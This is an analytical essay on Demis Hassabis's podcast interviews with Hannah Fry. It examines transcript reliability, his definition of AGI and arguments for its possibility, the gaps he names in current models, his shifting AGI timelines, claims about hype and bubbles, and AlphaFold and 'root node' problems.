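# Demis Hassabis's conversations with Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind: The Podcast

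## The podcast, the interviews and the sources

*Google DeepMind: The Podcast* is a series of interviews about artificial intelligence, presented by the mathematician Hannah Fry and commissioned by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory and was its chief executive until August 2026, was Fry's guest five times between September 2019 and December 2025. People go back to these conversations because the head of a leading AI laboratory rarely answers the same interviewer over six years. Hassabis's example of an impressive AI system in the first interview is one that plays the board game Go, while in the last he discusses models that run inside Google's search engine, and Fry reads his old remarks back to him.

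DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, the official transcript of the 2019 episode, opens with a biography. Hassabis grew up in North London, ranked second in the world at chess for his age at 13, and was designing computer games at 16. He studied computer science at Cambridge and then took a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, where he found that the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, is just as necessary for vivid imagination. He set up DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. European venture capitalists wanted a tenfold return within three to five years, so Hassabis looked for Silicon Valley billionaires who might wait ten or twenty years for a thousandfold return. He got one of them to listen by talking about chess at a party, where he argued that the game is fascinating because the bishop and the knight are worth the same but have completely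 different powers. The founders later sold the company to Google because, Hassabis told Fry, that would speed up the science.

The laboratory became known for AlphaGo, the first program to beat the world champion at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2024, according to eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division*.

Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. He and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, announced the change in a pair of messages to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it as senior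 vice president and reports to Pichai. He is in charge of frontier research and Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to concentrate on the big picture.

Reporters described the change less grandly. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported it alongside a months-long delay to a Gemini model and the departure of several top researchers to competitors. In *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers thought the change hardly mattered because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day, and Nolan (2026) likewise described it as formalizing a shift that had already begun. If Peers and Nolan are right, the most recent interviews are probably better evidence of where Hassabis wanted the laboratory to go than of how it worked from week to week.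 He gave all five interviews as chief executive, though, so when he says "we" in them he is speaking for the company.

### The five conversations

The dates and titles of the first four come from Google DeepMind's episode notes, and those of the fifth come from the list of recent episodes in Google DeepMind (2026).

| Date | Title | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2019 | Demis Hassabis: The interview | His route through chess, games and neuroscience; what AGI is; "root node" problems, whose solution would open the way to many others; bad actors |
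| 15 March 2022 | The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis | Why AGI is possible and how to reach it; consciousness; a meeting with Stephen Hawking |
| 14 August 2024 | Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis | The unexpected abilities of chatbots; hype; open models; regulation; safety |
| 21 November 2024 | AI for Science with Sir Paul Nurse, Demis Hassabis, Jennifer Doudna, and John Jumper | AI in biology; quantum computing; what computers can in principle do; audience questions |
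| 16 December 2025 | The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind) | What AI still lacks; simulated worlds; talk of a bubble; the economy after AGI |

As of 1 December 2026, the list had no newer episode with Hassabis, but it included a 19 November episode with Kavukcuoglu, which reunited him with Fry after seven years.

The podcast's format changed over time. The 2019 interview closes an eight-part series that Fry made over twelve months of visits to DeepMind. Her narration runs between Hassabis's answers, and an editor may have changed their order. The 2022 interview also closes a season. From August 2024 the show became a run of long studio conversations, mostly with one guest each. The November 2024 episode is an exception, which Fry and Hassabis recorded at the AI for Science Forum, where three other Nobel laureates also appeared.

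### What can be quoted

The written record is uneven, and that limits what anyone can pin on Hassabis word for word.

The 2019 transcript is the most reliable. DeepMind published it with the episode, included speaker names, and left in most of the hesitations. It contains occasional errors, such as "water salivation" for desalination (the removal of salt from seawater), but none that changes an argument.

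There are two transcripts of the December 2025 conversation, both automatic. StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025) keeps more of the spoken words, but it doesn't name the speakers and it gets technical terms wrong. For example, P = NP, a famous equation in computer science, becomes "P equals MP". The other transcript, of Google DeepMind's episode on Versolexis, names the speakers and reads more smoothly, but it omits or changes some important words. Hassabis tells Fry that commercial competition gets in the way of rigorous science, that DeepMind tries to do both, and that it is getting the balance right. In StationLM's version he then adds, "But it makes it harder." Versolexis leaves out that sentence, which makes him sound more comfortable than he was. Later Fry asks whether humans can do some things that machines "will never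 be able to manage". Versolexis has "ever" instead of "never", so the question no longer makes sense. It also omits Spinoza from Hassabis's remark about his two favourite philosophers, Kant and Spinoza.

So a quotation from 2025 is reasonably reliable where the two copies agree. Where they differ, StationLM's wording is usually more likely to be right, but the only way to be sure is to check the recording.

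The fullest written account of the August 2024 episode is *Demis Hassabis* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a set of time-stamped notes by a listener, Zach Stein-Perlman, from two days after its release. The notes are mostly paraphrase, but the words in quotation marks are Hassabis's. One long passage on regulation also looks close to verbatim, with square brackets where Stein-Perlman cut or replaced something, but it has no quotation marks and deserves more caution. The rest is Stein-Perlman's wording and should not be quoted as Hassabis's.

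The notes are also selective. Stein-Perlman was listening for safety and policy, and was "somewhat disappointed" at how little Hassabis said about risks and safety plans. According to the official description, Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024), Hassabis also explained what he meant by calling chatbots "unreasonably effective", and talked about models unexpectedly picking up concepts and abstraction. The notes omit all of this, including the phrase that gave the episode its title, so the absence of a subject from them is not evidence that Hassabis didn't discuss it.

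No transcripts of the March 2022 and November 2024 conversations have turned up, only descriptions. DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022) lists the topics and mentions that Hassabis disclosed Stephen Hawking's parting message to him, but doesn't include the message. Such descriptions are evidence that a subject came up, but not of what Hassabis thought about it.

Fry's references to earlier episodes help a little to fill the gaps, and two of them match other records. In December 2025 she recalled that Hassabis had talked about root node problems in their first interview, and the 2019 transcript has the passage. She also recalled him calling AI overhyped in the short term and underhyped in the long term, which matches Stein-Perlman's notes. Fry also said she had gone back to the transcript of the first interview and found Hassabis favouring a theory of consciousness in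 which our ancestors gained an advantage from understanding the inner states of others, and then turned that ability on themselves. The published 2019 transcript contains no such passage. Perhaps Fry had the unedited version, or was thinking of the 2022 episode, where consciousness was a main topic, but either way the published texts leave out some of what Hassabis told her.

### A company's own show

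Google DeepMind commissioned the show, according to its official page, *The Podcast*, which describes Fry as a bestselling author and a regular host of BBC programmes. An outside firm, Whistledown, produced the first series. Google DeepMind advertises the show with the words "No hype. No spin". Hassabis was franker about its purpose on DeepMind's older page for the series, where he hoped it would give people "a feeling for just how exhilarating an endeavour it is".

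Fry is a friendly host. At the end of the 2019 episode she told listeners that she was normally sceptical and had little time for "overly optimistic marketing talk", but that she was going to join Hassabis in being optimistic. In 2025 she told him he had "made pretty good" on his promise about root node problems. An interviewer with no tie to the company might not have made these compliments, though neither is dishonest.

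Fry does press Hassabis, and the best example is from December 2025. She quoted a recent remark of his that, if he'd had his way, "we would have left AI in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold, perhaps even cured cancer. She asked whether something had been lost. "I think we lost and gained something," he replied. According to StationLM, he had originally planned to approach AGI in careful steps in the laboratory, studying each system before building the next and producing useful tools for science and medicine along the way. Then chatbots turned out to work at scale, and people liked them. That set off what he called a "pretty crazy race condition" between companies and even countries. He said the race had also helped by bringing in far more resources and letting the public try systems only a couple of months behind the best.

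This is a real concession from Hassabis, who runs one of the competitors, and Fry got it by preparing well. She next asked whether progress had stalled, and didn't ask what Google DeepMind would give up to slow the race down.

In a long answer about bad actors in 2019, Hassabis said that DeepMind had committed not to work on certain applications, "things like military and surveillance", and that "we certainly wouldn't do it ourselves". Fry then asked whether other companies were following DeepMind's lead on ethics, but not whether the commitment bound Google, which already owned DeepMind, or who could undo it. That omission looks more serious now. In April 2026 Google made a deal with the Pentagon that allows the military to use its technology, and Axios reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over it. A follow-up in 2019 might have produced only more reassurance,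 but it would have given listeners a better idea of how much the promise covered.

Judging by these two transcripts, Fry presses Hassabis much harder on his ideas than on his company's conduct. The interviews are strong evidence of what he believes, or at least of what he was willing to say in public, but they need outside support as evidence that DeepMind did what he said it would.

### AGI as Hassabis defined it in 2019

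Near the middle of the first interview, Fry asked what DeepMind meant by its ultimate goal. Hassabis said there was no agreed definition of AGI, but that he and Legg defined human-level AGI as a system that can do "the full spectrum of cognitive tasks that humans can" at least as well as humans do. He described AGI in general more loosely, as a system capable of a wide range of tasks. The stricter definition is the one that matters for the later interviews, because by 2025 he was saying that an AGI should be consistent "across the board".

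The word "full" makes the definition demanding. A program that beats every human at Go, or at a hundred such things, is not AGI if it fails at some other mental task that people manage. The word "cognitive" makes the definition easier to meet, since it leaves out physical skill. "Humans" is vague because Hassabis did not say whether the comparison is with an ordinary adult or with the best specialist in each task. A system could meet the first standard long before the second, so two people could accept this definition and still disagree, in good faith, about whether a given system meets it.

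Hassabis bases his belief that such a system is possible on neuroscience. He told Fry that the brain is "the only existence proof we have" that intelligence is possible, so AI researchers would be crazy to ignore it. He said it can inspire new algorithms and help researchers decide which existing ones deserve more effort. His example was reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers invented it before scientists discovered, in the 1990s, that the brain does a form of it too. Since the brain is a general intelligence, reinforcement learning could plausibly be part of an artificial one, so it's worth pursuing even when early attempts fail.

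The argument shows that a physical thing can be generally intelligent and gives some guidance about the ingredients, but not whether the known ingredients are enough or how long any missing ones will take to find. Hassabis was interested in the brain's algorithms and overall architecture. He didn't want to copy it neuron by neuron, and he expected the details to differ in silicon.

Fry then asked Hassabis how he would know when he was done. He called that a philosophical issue and named some moments he was waiting for. The biggest would be an AI system making a scientific discovery "of Nobel prize-winning level", which he thought would take some kind of true creativity. He was also waiting for a system that could converse naturally and one that could learn abstract concepts. He said in September 2019 that the field was "nowhere near" any of this.

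He called these signposts, and they are not a complete test, because a system could do all three and still fall short of the full spectrum. Some are also easier to verify than others. Scientists have long experience judging whether a discovery is of Nobel quality, and anyone can try talking to a machine, but Hassabis named no experiment that would show a system had learned an abstract concept rather than just imitating people who had. Natural conversation came first, with the chatbots, and by December 2025 he was explaining to Fry why systems that could talk fluently about almost anything were still not AGI.

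## What AGI still lacks and when Hassabis expects it

Hassabis treats the gap between a fluent chatbot and AGI as a list of research problems, because he believes no inherent limit prevents computers from matching the human mind. He gave his reasons most fully in December 2025, after Fry asked whether humans would always have some ability that machines lack.

### Why Hassabis thinks AGI is possible

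His argument, which he spread over the 2019 and 2025 interviews, goes like this:

1. The human brain is a physical thing with general intelligence, so general intelligence can exist.
2. What the brain does is process information.
3. Nobody has found anything in nature that a computer couldn't, in principle, compute.
4. So a computer could, in principle, do what the brain does.

In 2019, Hassabis called the brain an existence proof of intelligence. He has also told the podcaster Harry Stebbings, in an interview on Versolexis, that this is why the human mind sets the bar for AGI.

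To test the idea that the brain only processes information, Fry asked whether a classical (non-quantum) computer could reproduce sensations such as the warmth of the studio lights and the feel of the desk. Hassabis said it could. Such things reach us through our senses and feel different from one another, he said, but "in the end, it's all information". AGI only has to perform cognitive tasks, so someone who thinks that felt warmth is more than information can still accept that AGI is possible.

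A problem is computable if a Turing machine can always reach the right answer in a finite number of steps. The mathematician Alan Turing described this imaginary machine in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules, and an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can do whatever it can. Turing also proved that some problems are not computable. For instance, no program can examine every other program and always tell whether it will eventually stop. Hassabis claims that nobody has found anything non-computable in the physical universe. "So far," Fry said, and he agreed. He called his view a guess, and he works from it "until physics shows me otherwise".

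Hassabis brought up the physicist Roger Penrose, who believes that quantum effects play a part in the brain. If Penrose is right, Hassabis said, classical machines will never have whatever those effects provide. This conflates whether a classical computer could simulate the brain in principle with whether it could do so in practice. A classical computer can simulate anything that obeys standard quantum mechanics, so quantum effects alone wouldn't make the brain non-computable. They could make simulating it impractical, because a full description of 300 two-state particles can take 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Hassabis suspects that data from quantum systems might let a classical computer learn a shortcut, and a quantum computer might avoid much of the computation anyway.

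Penrose's own view, set out in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), is more radical. He thinks no computation can produce human mathematical insight, so the brain must use some non-computable physical process that even a quantum computer couldn't reproduce. Nobody has found such a process, and it would rule out AGI only if some mental task couldn't be done without it, since an AGI can do a task differently from a human. Penrose's candidate for such a task was mathematics, where AI has made great progress over the past year. That progress doesn't refute him, because a machine could in principle find any formal proof by trying every string of symbols, but it makes it harder to name a task that computers can't do.

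Hassabis would like to settle the matter by experiment. He wants to build AGI, treat it as a simulation of the mind, and compare it with the human mind to see what it lacks, perhaps creativity, emotion or dreaming. But anything missing might only show that the engineers had built the wrong system.

Hassabis also moves rather freely between what is computable in principle and what is computable in practice, which are very different. He told Fry that perhaps everything in the universe is "computationally tractable", meaning computable in a reasonable time. As evidence he offered Go and protein folding, where he thinks classical computers have gone "way beyond" the usual view of complexity theorists, who study how much work problems take. He mentioned their equation P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as some fixed power of the problem's size, such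 as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most experts suspect that the two classes differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but impractically slow to find.

These are statements about the worst case. To show that the experts are wrong, an algorithm would have to solve every instance of a hard problem and remain efficient as the instances grew. AlphaGo plays only on a 19-by-19 board, and it beat the best humans without proving that any of its moves was the best available. With proteins, nature has already removed many of the difficult cases. Hassabis made this point at Stanford in 2026, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. He said that real proteins fold in milliseconds, so there must be some physical process that leads to the right shape, and a learning system could learn enough of the pattern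 to guide a search. An arbitrary chain of amino acids may have no such pattern.

The results in Go and protein folding support the claim that the problems people set themselves or find in nature often have a structure that a machine can learn. AGI depends on that claim. The results don't make the worst case any easier, but brains don't solve the worst case either.

### The gaps Hassabis named in December 2025

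In Google DeepMind's December 2025 episode, Fry asked why models that win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, still make basic mistakes in high school maths. Hassabis called consistency one of the main things to fix before AGI. The same systems that reached gold-medal standard could fail a fairly trivial logic problem phrased in a certain way and couldn't play a decent game of chess, a pattern people call jagged intelligence.

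Some of these faults have simple causes. A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, which often contain more than one letter, so it may miscount the letters in a word. Hassabis plans to fix each fault of this kind "and then you can see what's left". That is sensible, but what's left could be large. Chess looks harder to fix than spelling, since a player has to keep track of a position and look several moves ahead, and a better way of processing text wouldn't supply either skill.

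Models also need to check their work. By late 2025, leading models could spend extra time "thinking" before they answered, but Hassabis said they didn't reliably use that time to double-check themselves or to run tools that would catch a mistake. He put progress on this at "maybe" 50%, but didn't explain what he was measuring.

A related gap is that models sometimes answer when they should decline, which Hassabis said causes many of their false statements. Fry asked whether Gemini could give a confidence score, as AlphaFold does for its predictions, and he thought it could. Fry pointed out that a language model already calculates a probability for each next token. He replied that this doesn't measure the model's confidence in a whole statement.

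For example, suppose a model is certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but is equally likely to write "Canberra is the capital" and "The capital is Canberra". Each sentence has a probability of only one half, despite the model's certainty about the fact. Conversely, once a model has written the first word of a wrong name, the rest of the name may follow with a probability close to one. Hassabis proposes having the model review what it has just produced and training it to report its uncertainty. He expects better models to assess their own knowledge more accurately. He admitted that AlphaFold had an easier job because its task was much more limited.

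Hassabis had less to offer on continual learning, which he called a "critical missing piece" without giving Fry a method for supplying it. Developers train a model, refine it and release it, and after that it doesn't learn from experience as a person would. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes him a month later as saying the problem "has not been cracked yet", and also lists better memory and more efficient use of the context window (the material a model can consider at once) as work to do. A long context window can partly substitute for learning, because a model can use yesterday's notes if someone includes them in today's input, but the model itself doesn't become more skilled.

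### World models and the physics tests

Hassabis told Fry that world models were probably his longest-standing passion. He admitted that language contains more about the world than he had expected, but he thinks much physical knowledge, such as the angles of a robot's joints, smells, or how objects move through a space, rarely gets into words. Robots and assistants that work through a camera in the user's glasses need that knowledge.

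Google DeepMind has been working on this with two systems. Genie generates a virtual world that responds to whoever is moving around in it. SIMA is an agent that carries out instructions and can play commercial games such as *No Man's Sky*. Researchers put SIMA inside worlds as Genie generated them. Hassabis hopes this will become a training loop in which Genie generates whatever SIMA needs to practise, through millions of increasingly difficult tasks that no human has to design.

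But SIMA would also learn Genie's mistakes. Fry asked how Hassabis could tell real physics from physics that only looks plausible, and he said his team was building a benchmark to test this. The researchers use game engines, which calculate motion accurately, to create simple experiments such as balls rolling down tracks, then check whether a model has captured Newton's three laws of motion. In December 2025, models had captured the laws only approximately, so their videos could fool a casual viewer but weren't accurate enough for robotics.

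This result counts against Hassabis's claim in the same conversation that if a model can generate a realistic world, then "in a sense" it must have understood it. A video can look realistic even if the acceleration in it is wrong. His benchmark is a better test of understanding because it checks whether the numbers are right. He eventually wants to merge Gemini, the image tools and the world models into one model, which he said might be a candidate for "Proto-AGI".

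### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Fry asked whether today's models could follow the path of DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved through play. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and became stronger than AlphaGo by playing against itself. Hassabis said current models are at the AlphaGo stage, or not quite there. They compress what humans have put on the internet, and researchers are still learning how to add a reliable search, like the one AlphaGo used to explore the moves its model rated as promising. He would try for an AlphaZero-like system that discovers knowledge for itself only after that works.

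Hassabis briefly mentioned that the analogy has a limit, because Go was easier "because it was just a game". Every game of Go has a winner, so a program can play millions of games and find out each time whether it won. Few real tasks have such a clear result. Mathematics and programming come closest, because a computer can often verify the answer, and Hassabis said models could generate practically unlimited training data of their own in those fields. If he's right, the AlphaZero step should come first in mathematics and code, and much later in work whose quality only an experienced person can judge.

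Hassabis expects AGI to require new ideas as well as larger models. He said Google DeepMind divides its effort about equally between innovation and scaling, which means building bigger systems with more data and computing power. That split is only a rough guide, since he didn't say whether he was counting staff, money or computing time. He denied that scaling had hit a wall and said its returns were diminishing but still well worth the money. The belief that new ideas are needed is convenient for Hassabis, who told Fry that if the field needs more scientific breakthroughs, he would back his own laboratory to make them. But he also has a reason for it beyond self-interest, since scaling alone gives no obvious answer to continual learning.

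### The dates

In August 2024 Hassabis told Fry that DeepMind had begun in 2010 as a 20-year project and was on track, which points to 2030. He also said he "wouldn't be surprised" if AGI came in the next decade (by 2034), which is weaker than a forecast and compatible with the 2030 date. In December 2025 he mentioned "5 to 10 years" while complaining that governments weren't preparing fast enough.

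Hassabis has often made bolder forecasts outside the podcast. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was three to five years away. In April 2026 he called AGI within five years very likely, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. His latest forecast is two to three years, from an October 2026 Wall Street Journal profile that Kanchwala cites in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

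| When | Forecast | Source | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 20-year project on track | Fry's podcast | 2030 |
| August 2024 | "In the next decade" | Fry's podcast | By 2034 |
| January 2025 | Three to five years | Kantrowitz | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | Fry's podcast | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | 澎湃新闻 | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | McDowell | 2029 to 2031 |
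| October 2026 | Two to three years | Kanchwala | 2028 to 2029 |

For the June entry, the automatic transcript has "20, 30 plus or minus a year", but Hassabis had just said AGI was only a few years away, so he must have meant the year 2030. In the same talk he explained his often-repeated line that we are in "the foothills of the singularity". By "singularity" he meant the new human era that AGI would bring.

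Hassabis's forecast hardly moved on the podcast, and 2030 fits everything he told Fry. Across all the interviews, it moved later and then earlier. The December 2025 range begins about where the January 2025 range ends, and the October 2026 range falls back within the January 2025 range. An estimate of "2028 to 2030" made in January 2025 would therefore not have needed to change. Kanchwala notes that other outlets report longer estimates from early 2026, so the forecast may have shifted more than these interviews show.

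Hassabis describes himself as "updating nearer and nearer", and in 2026 he did. Some of the change is due to time passing, since a forecast of three to five years would shorten by several months between spring and October even if his expected dates stayed the same. But the far end of his range fell by two years, which is more than the elapsed time can explain.

Hassabis hasn't given much of a reason for the new estimate. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, says it is an open question what technical progress led to it. 澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, including a $2.1 billion funding round, but raising money for drug discovery is little evidence of progress on continual learning. The best explanation is in the Stanford talk, where Hassabis said that agents had become genuinely useful in people's work that year and that several things he had expected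 later had already arrived.

### The claims against the evidence of 2026

In August 2024 Hassabis told Fry that nobody knew how to design a system that could come up with the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

That was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and few people in 2024 would have expected it to be solved so soon. But Hassabis had been talking about posing the hypothesis, not proving it. He had already made this distinction in January 2025, when he told Kantrowitz that an AGI should be able to invent its own conjectures, "not just prove existing ones". Someone looking for a proof knows what to look for and can check whether they have found it. Riemann had to notice a pattern and judge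 that it was worth other people's time, a judgement that no proof checker can confirm.

The AlphaZero analogy also suggests that AI would succeed at proofs first, because a computer can check them. A proof doesn't show that models are reliable in work that a computer can't check, or that they can keep learning after release. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis but still has the gaps Hassabis named in December 2025 is not AGI by his definition.

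In 2019, Hassabis told Fry he was waiting for three signs, and progress on them has varied. One of them, natural conversation, came with chatbots, in a way he didn't foresee. He said at Stanford that the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how well models could learn language from the internet without acting in the world. He suspects that human testers help, because their approval and disapproval pass on a little of their own experience of the world.

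If mathematics counts despite having no Nobel Prize, there has also been a discovery of Nobel Prize level, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Hassabis wanted the sign to show "some kind of true creativity", and he has since proposed a stricter measure that he calls the Einstein Test. As Kanchwala describes it, researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

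It's a good test of invention but awkward to run. The surviving text from before 1911 is a tiny fraction of what modern models learn from, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. A success would also need careful interpretation, because the system would start with some of the most important pieces of general relativity. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907, and the geometry he needed already existed.

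The learning of abstract concepts is the hardest sign to judge. It's hard to see how a model could help prove deep theorems without some grasp of the concepts in them. Yet the video models of December 2025 hadn't learned Newton's laws exactly from the vast number of moving objects they had seen, even though good chatbots could recite the laws. The closest Hassabis has come to an experiment for this sign is the balls rolling down tracks. If a model got their motion right, and then did the same with a kind of motion it had never seen, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the concept.

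## Hype, AlphaFold and society after AGI

Hassabis told Fry in August 2024 that people expect too much of AI in the short term and too little in the long term, and when she reminded him of this in December 2025, he said he still agreed. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped*, he thought in 2024 that many people and start-ups were claiming AI could do things it couldn't do yet, and that venture capitalists were chasing "crazy ideas". But he thought people still underestimated AGI, which he hoped would help cure diseases, supply clean energy and solve climate change.

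"Overhyped" can mean that start-ups promise products that don't work, that investors pay too much for companies, or that forecasters expect AI to improve faster than it does. Hassabis could be right about the start-ups and investors but wrong about the forecasters. For example, a company that sold an AI agent in 2024 to run a customer's accounts unsupervised would have been overhyping its product, because no model could do that then. But if models could do it by 2026, an expert who had predicted 2035 would have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

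Something like this seems to have happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. Todd had expected models to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

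Todd has a stake in this result because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. "Almost everyone" is also probably too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that the median was mostly close. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 62% and models reached 82%. These forecasts were either about right or too low, and neither study suggests that people generally expected too much of AI's abilities.

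Hassabis may well have been right about the products on sale in August 2024. But he repeated the claim in December 2025, and within nine months models had more than doubled their FrontierMath score. If he meant that people were overestimating what AI would soon be able to do, it was a bad time to repeat it. He may instead have been talking about money, since Fry had asked about a bubble and he went on to discuss valuations.

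The long-term half of the claim is still open. Todd notes that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters expected. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, calls the economy "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential growth in what AI agents can do. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) explain this by distinguishing agents' competence at individual skills from their ability to work together. A company could have a thousand excellent AI programmers and gain little if they kept undoing one another's work. Imas, Koh and Legg expect the most visible changes to come once agents coordinate well enough, and wages to change before employment.

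If they're right, a mostly unchanged economy in 2026 is compatible with Hassabis's long-term claim. But almost any length of delay would also be compatible with it, at least until someone measures coordination properly, which most benchmarks don't do.

### The bubble

Fry asked what would happen if there was an AI bubble and it burst. Hassabis said parts of the industry were probably in bubbles, such as start-ups that had barely begun but were raising their first money at valuations of tens of billions of dollars. He saw a lot of real business behind the valuations of the big technology companies, though he added that "it remains to be seen". He thinks the boom is an overreaction to an earlier underreaction, when DeepMind was starting and hardly anyone believed in AI.

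The distinction is reasonable, and some evidence supports it. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. But revenue isn't profit, and theirs doesn't justify the price of a start-up with no product.

It is also the answer one would expect from Google. Hassabis saw the clearest bubble among young companies that compete with Google for researchers and money. He said Google was well placed whether or not the bubble burst, because it has its own AI chips and can put Gemini into Search, email, YouTube and Chrome without waiting for new AI products to pay off. That's plausible, and a crash might help Google by removing rivals. But he didn't tell Fry what a crash would do to everyone else who had invested, or to research that depends on the boom.

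### AlphaFold and root node problems

AlphaFold is Hassabis's best evidence that AI will matter in the long term. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids.

Predicting a protein's shape was hard because there were so many possibilities. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis estimates that an average protein has roughly 10^300 possible shapes. A computer that had tried a trillion shapes a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^30. Biologists had worked out shapes in the laboratory, one at a time, with expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. Over 30 to 40 years they collected about 150,000, which Hassabis says was "just about enough" for AlphaFold to learn the patterns. It could then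 predict the shape of an unfamiliar protein in seconds. DeepMind ran it on all 200 million proteins known to science and put the results in a free database.

Biologists have used AlphaFold 2's predictions to help work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a huge assembly of proteins that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus, and to study enzymes that break down plastic. Google DeepMind lists both among the subjects Hassabis and Fry discussed in November 2024. AlphaFold 2 shows a protein as a still structure, although proteins move. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how pairs of molecules interact, but a living cell has long cascades of interactions among many molecules.

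In December 2025 Hassabis called AlphaFold the proof that AI could solve root node problems. It proves that AI can solve one, but protein folding was an unusually suitable problem. It had all three features that he told Manyika he looks for: a vast number of possible combinations to search, enough data (or a simulator that can generate some), and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise.

His next targets fit less well. He told Fry he would "love to do" a room-temperature superconductor, a material that carries electricity without loss and needs no cooling. There are many combinations of atoms to search, but every superconductor physicists had confirmed by then needed either cold or enormous pressure, so a model would have had no successful example to learn from.

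Fusion suits AI only in part. Google DeepMind had just expanded its partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a start-up that works on tokamaks, reactors that use magnets to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, away from the walls. Controlling the plasma suits AI because simulators can supply data and success is clearly defined. Building a power station that runs for decades at a reasonable price is a different sort of problem. Protein folding was still Hassabis's one solved example at the end of 2025. The fusion work was still a collaboration and the materials work was still an ambition, six years after he had described both to Fry.

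Solving a root node problem is also supposed to make it possible to solve others, but AlphaFold is weaker evidence for that. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a drug that fits it. They still need to find out whether the drug is safe and whether acting on that protein helps the patient.

### From cheap energy to clean water

Hassabis gave his fullest example of a root node in DeepMind's 2019 episode. If someone found a source of cheap, clean, renewable energy, he said, "you would automatically solve the water access problem". Seawater is plentiful and desalination already works, but it uses more energy than poor countries can afford. Cheap energy would make desalination cheap enough to give everyone clean water. It's a good example because the steps are easy to follow, but each step also depends on other conditions.

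First, AI has to help find the energy source. Hassabis imagined a system like AlphaZero finding a solar material twice as efficient as existing ones, or a battery that was 50% more efficient, cost a tenth as much and lasted ten times as long. (Lithium-ion batteries already return about 90% of the energy used to charge them, so he presumably meant that the battery would store 50% more.) Somebody then has to make the material, check that it behaves as the model predicted, and learn to manufacture it cheaply in bulk.

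The energy also has to be cheap where people need the water. Sunlight is free and fusion fuel would cost very little, but most of the price of solar power comes from building the equipment and connecting it to users, and the same would probably be true of fusion. Poor countries also often pay higher interest on loans for such projects.

Energy accounts for very roughly a third to a half of the cost of desalinated water from a modern plant, and the rest goes on construction, membranes, staff and finance. If electricity became almost free, the water would get much cheaper, but it would still be too expensive for some of the people Hassabis was talking about.

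Desalinated water also has to reach the people who need it. Lifting a tonne of water by 1,000 metres takes at least 2.7 kilowatt-hours, not much less than desalinating it, so cheap energy would help inland towns as well, but they would still need pipes. Many communities without clean water have a river or a well nearby but lack treatment, sewers and someone to maintain them.

So "automatically" is too strong, and Hassabis partly admitted this in 2019 when he added that desalination might have to improve too. He was more careful in December 2025, when he told Fry that cheap energy would make many other things "viable", including desalination plants almost everywhere and rocket fuel made by splitting seawater into hydrogen and oxygen. That seems right, since energy is an obstacle to all of these and removing it would help a great deal even if other obstacles remained.

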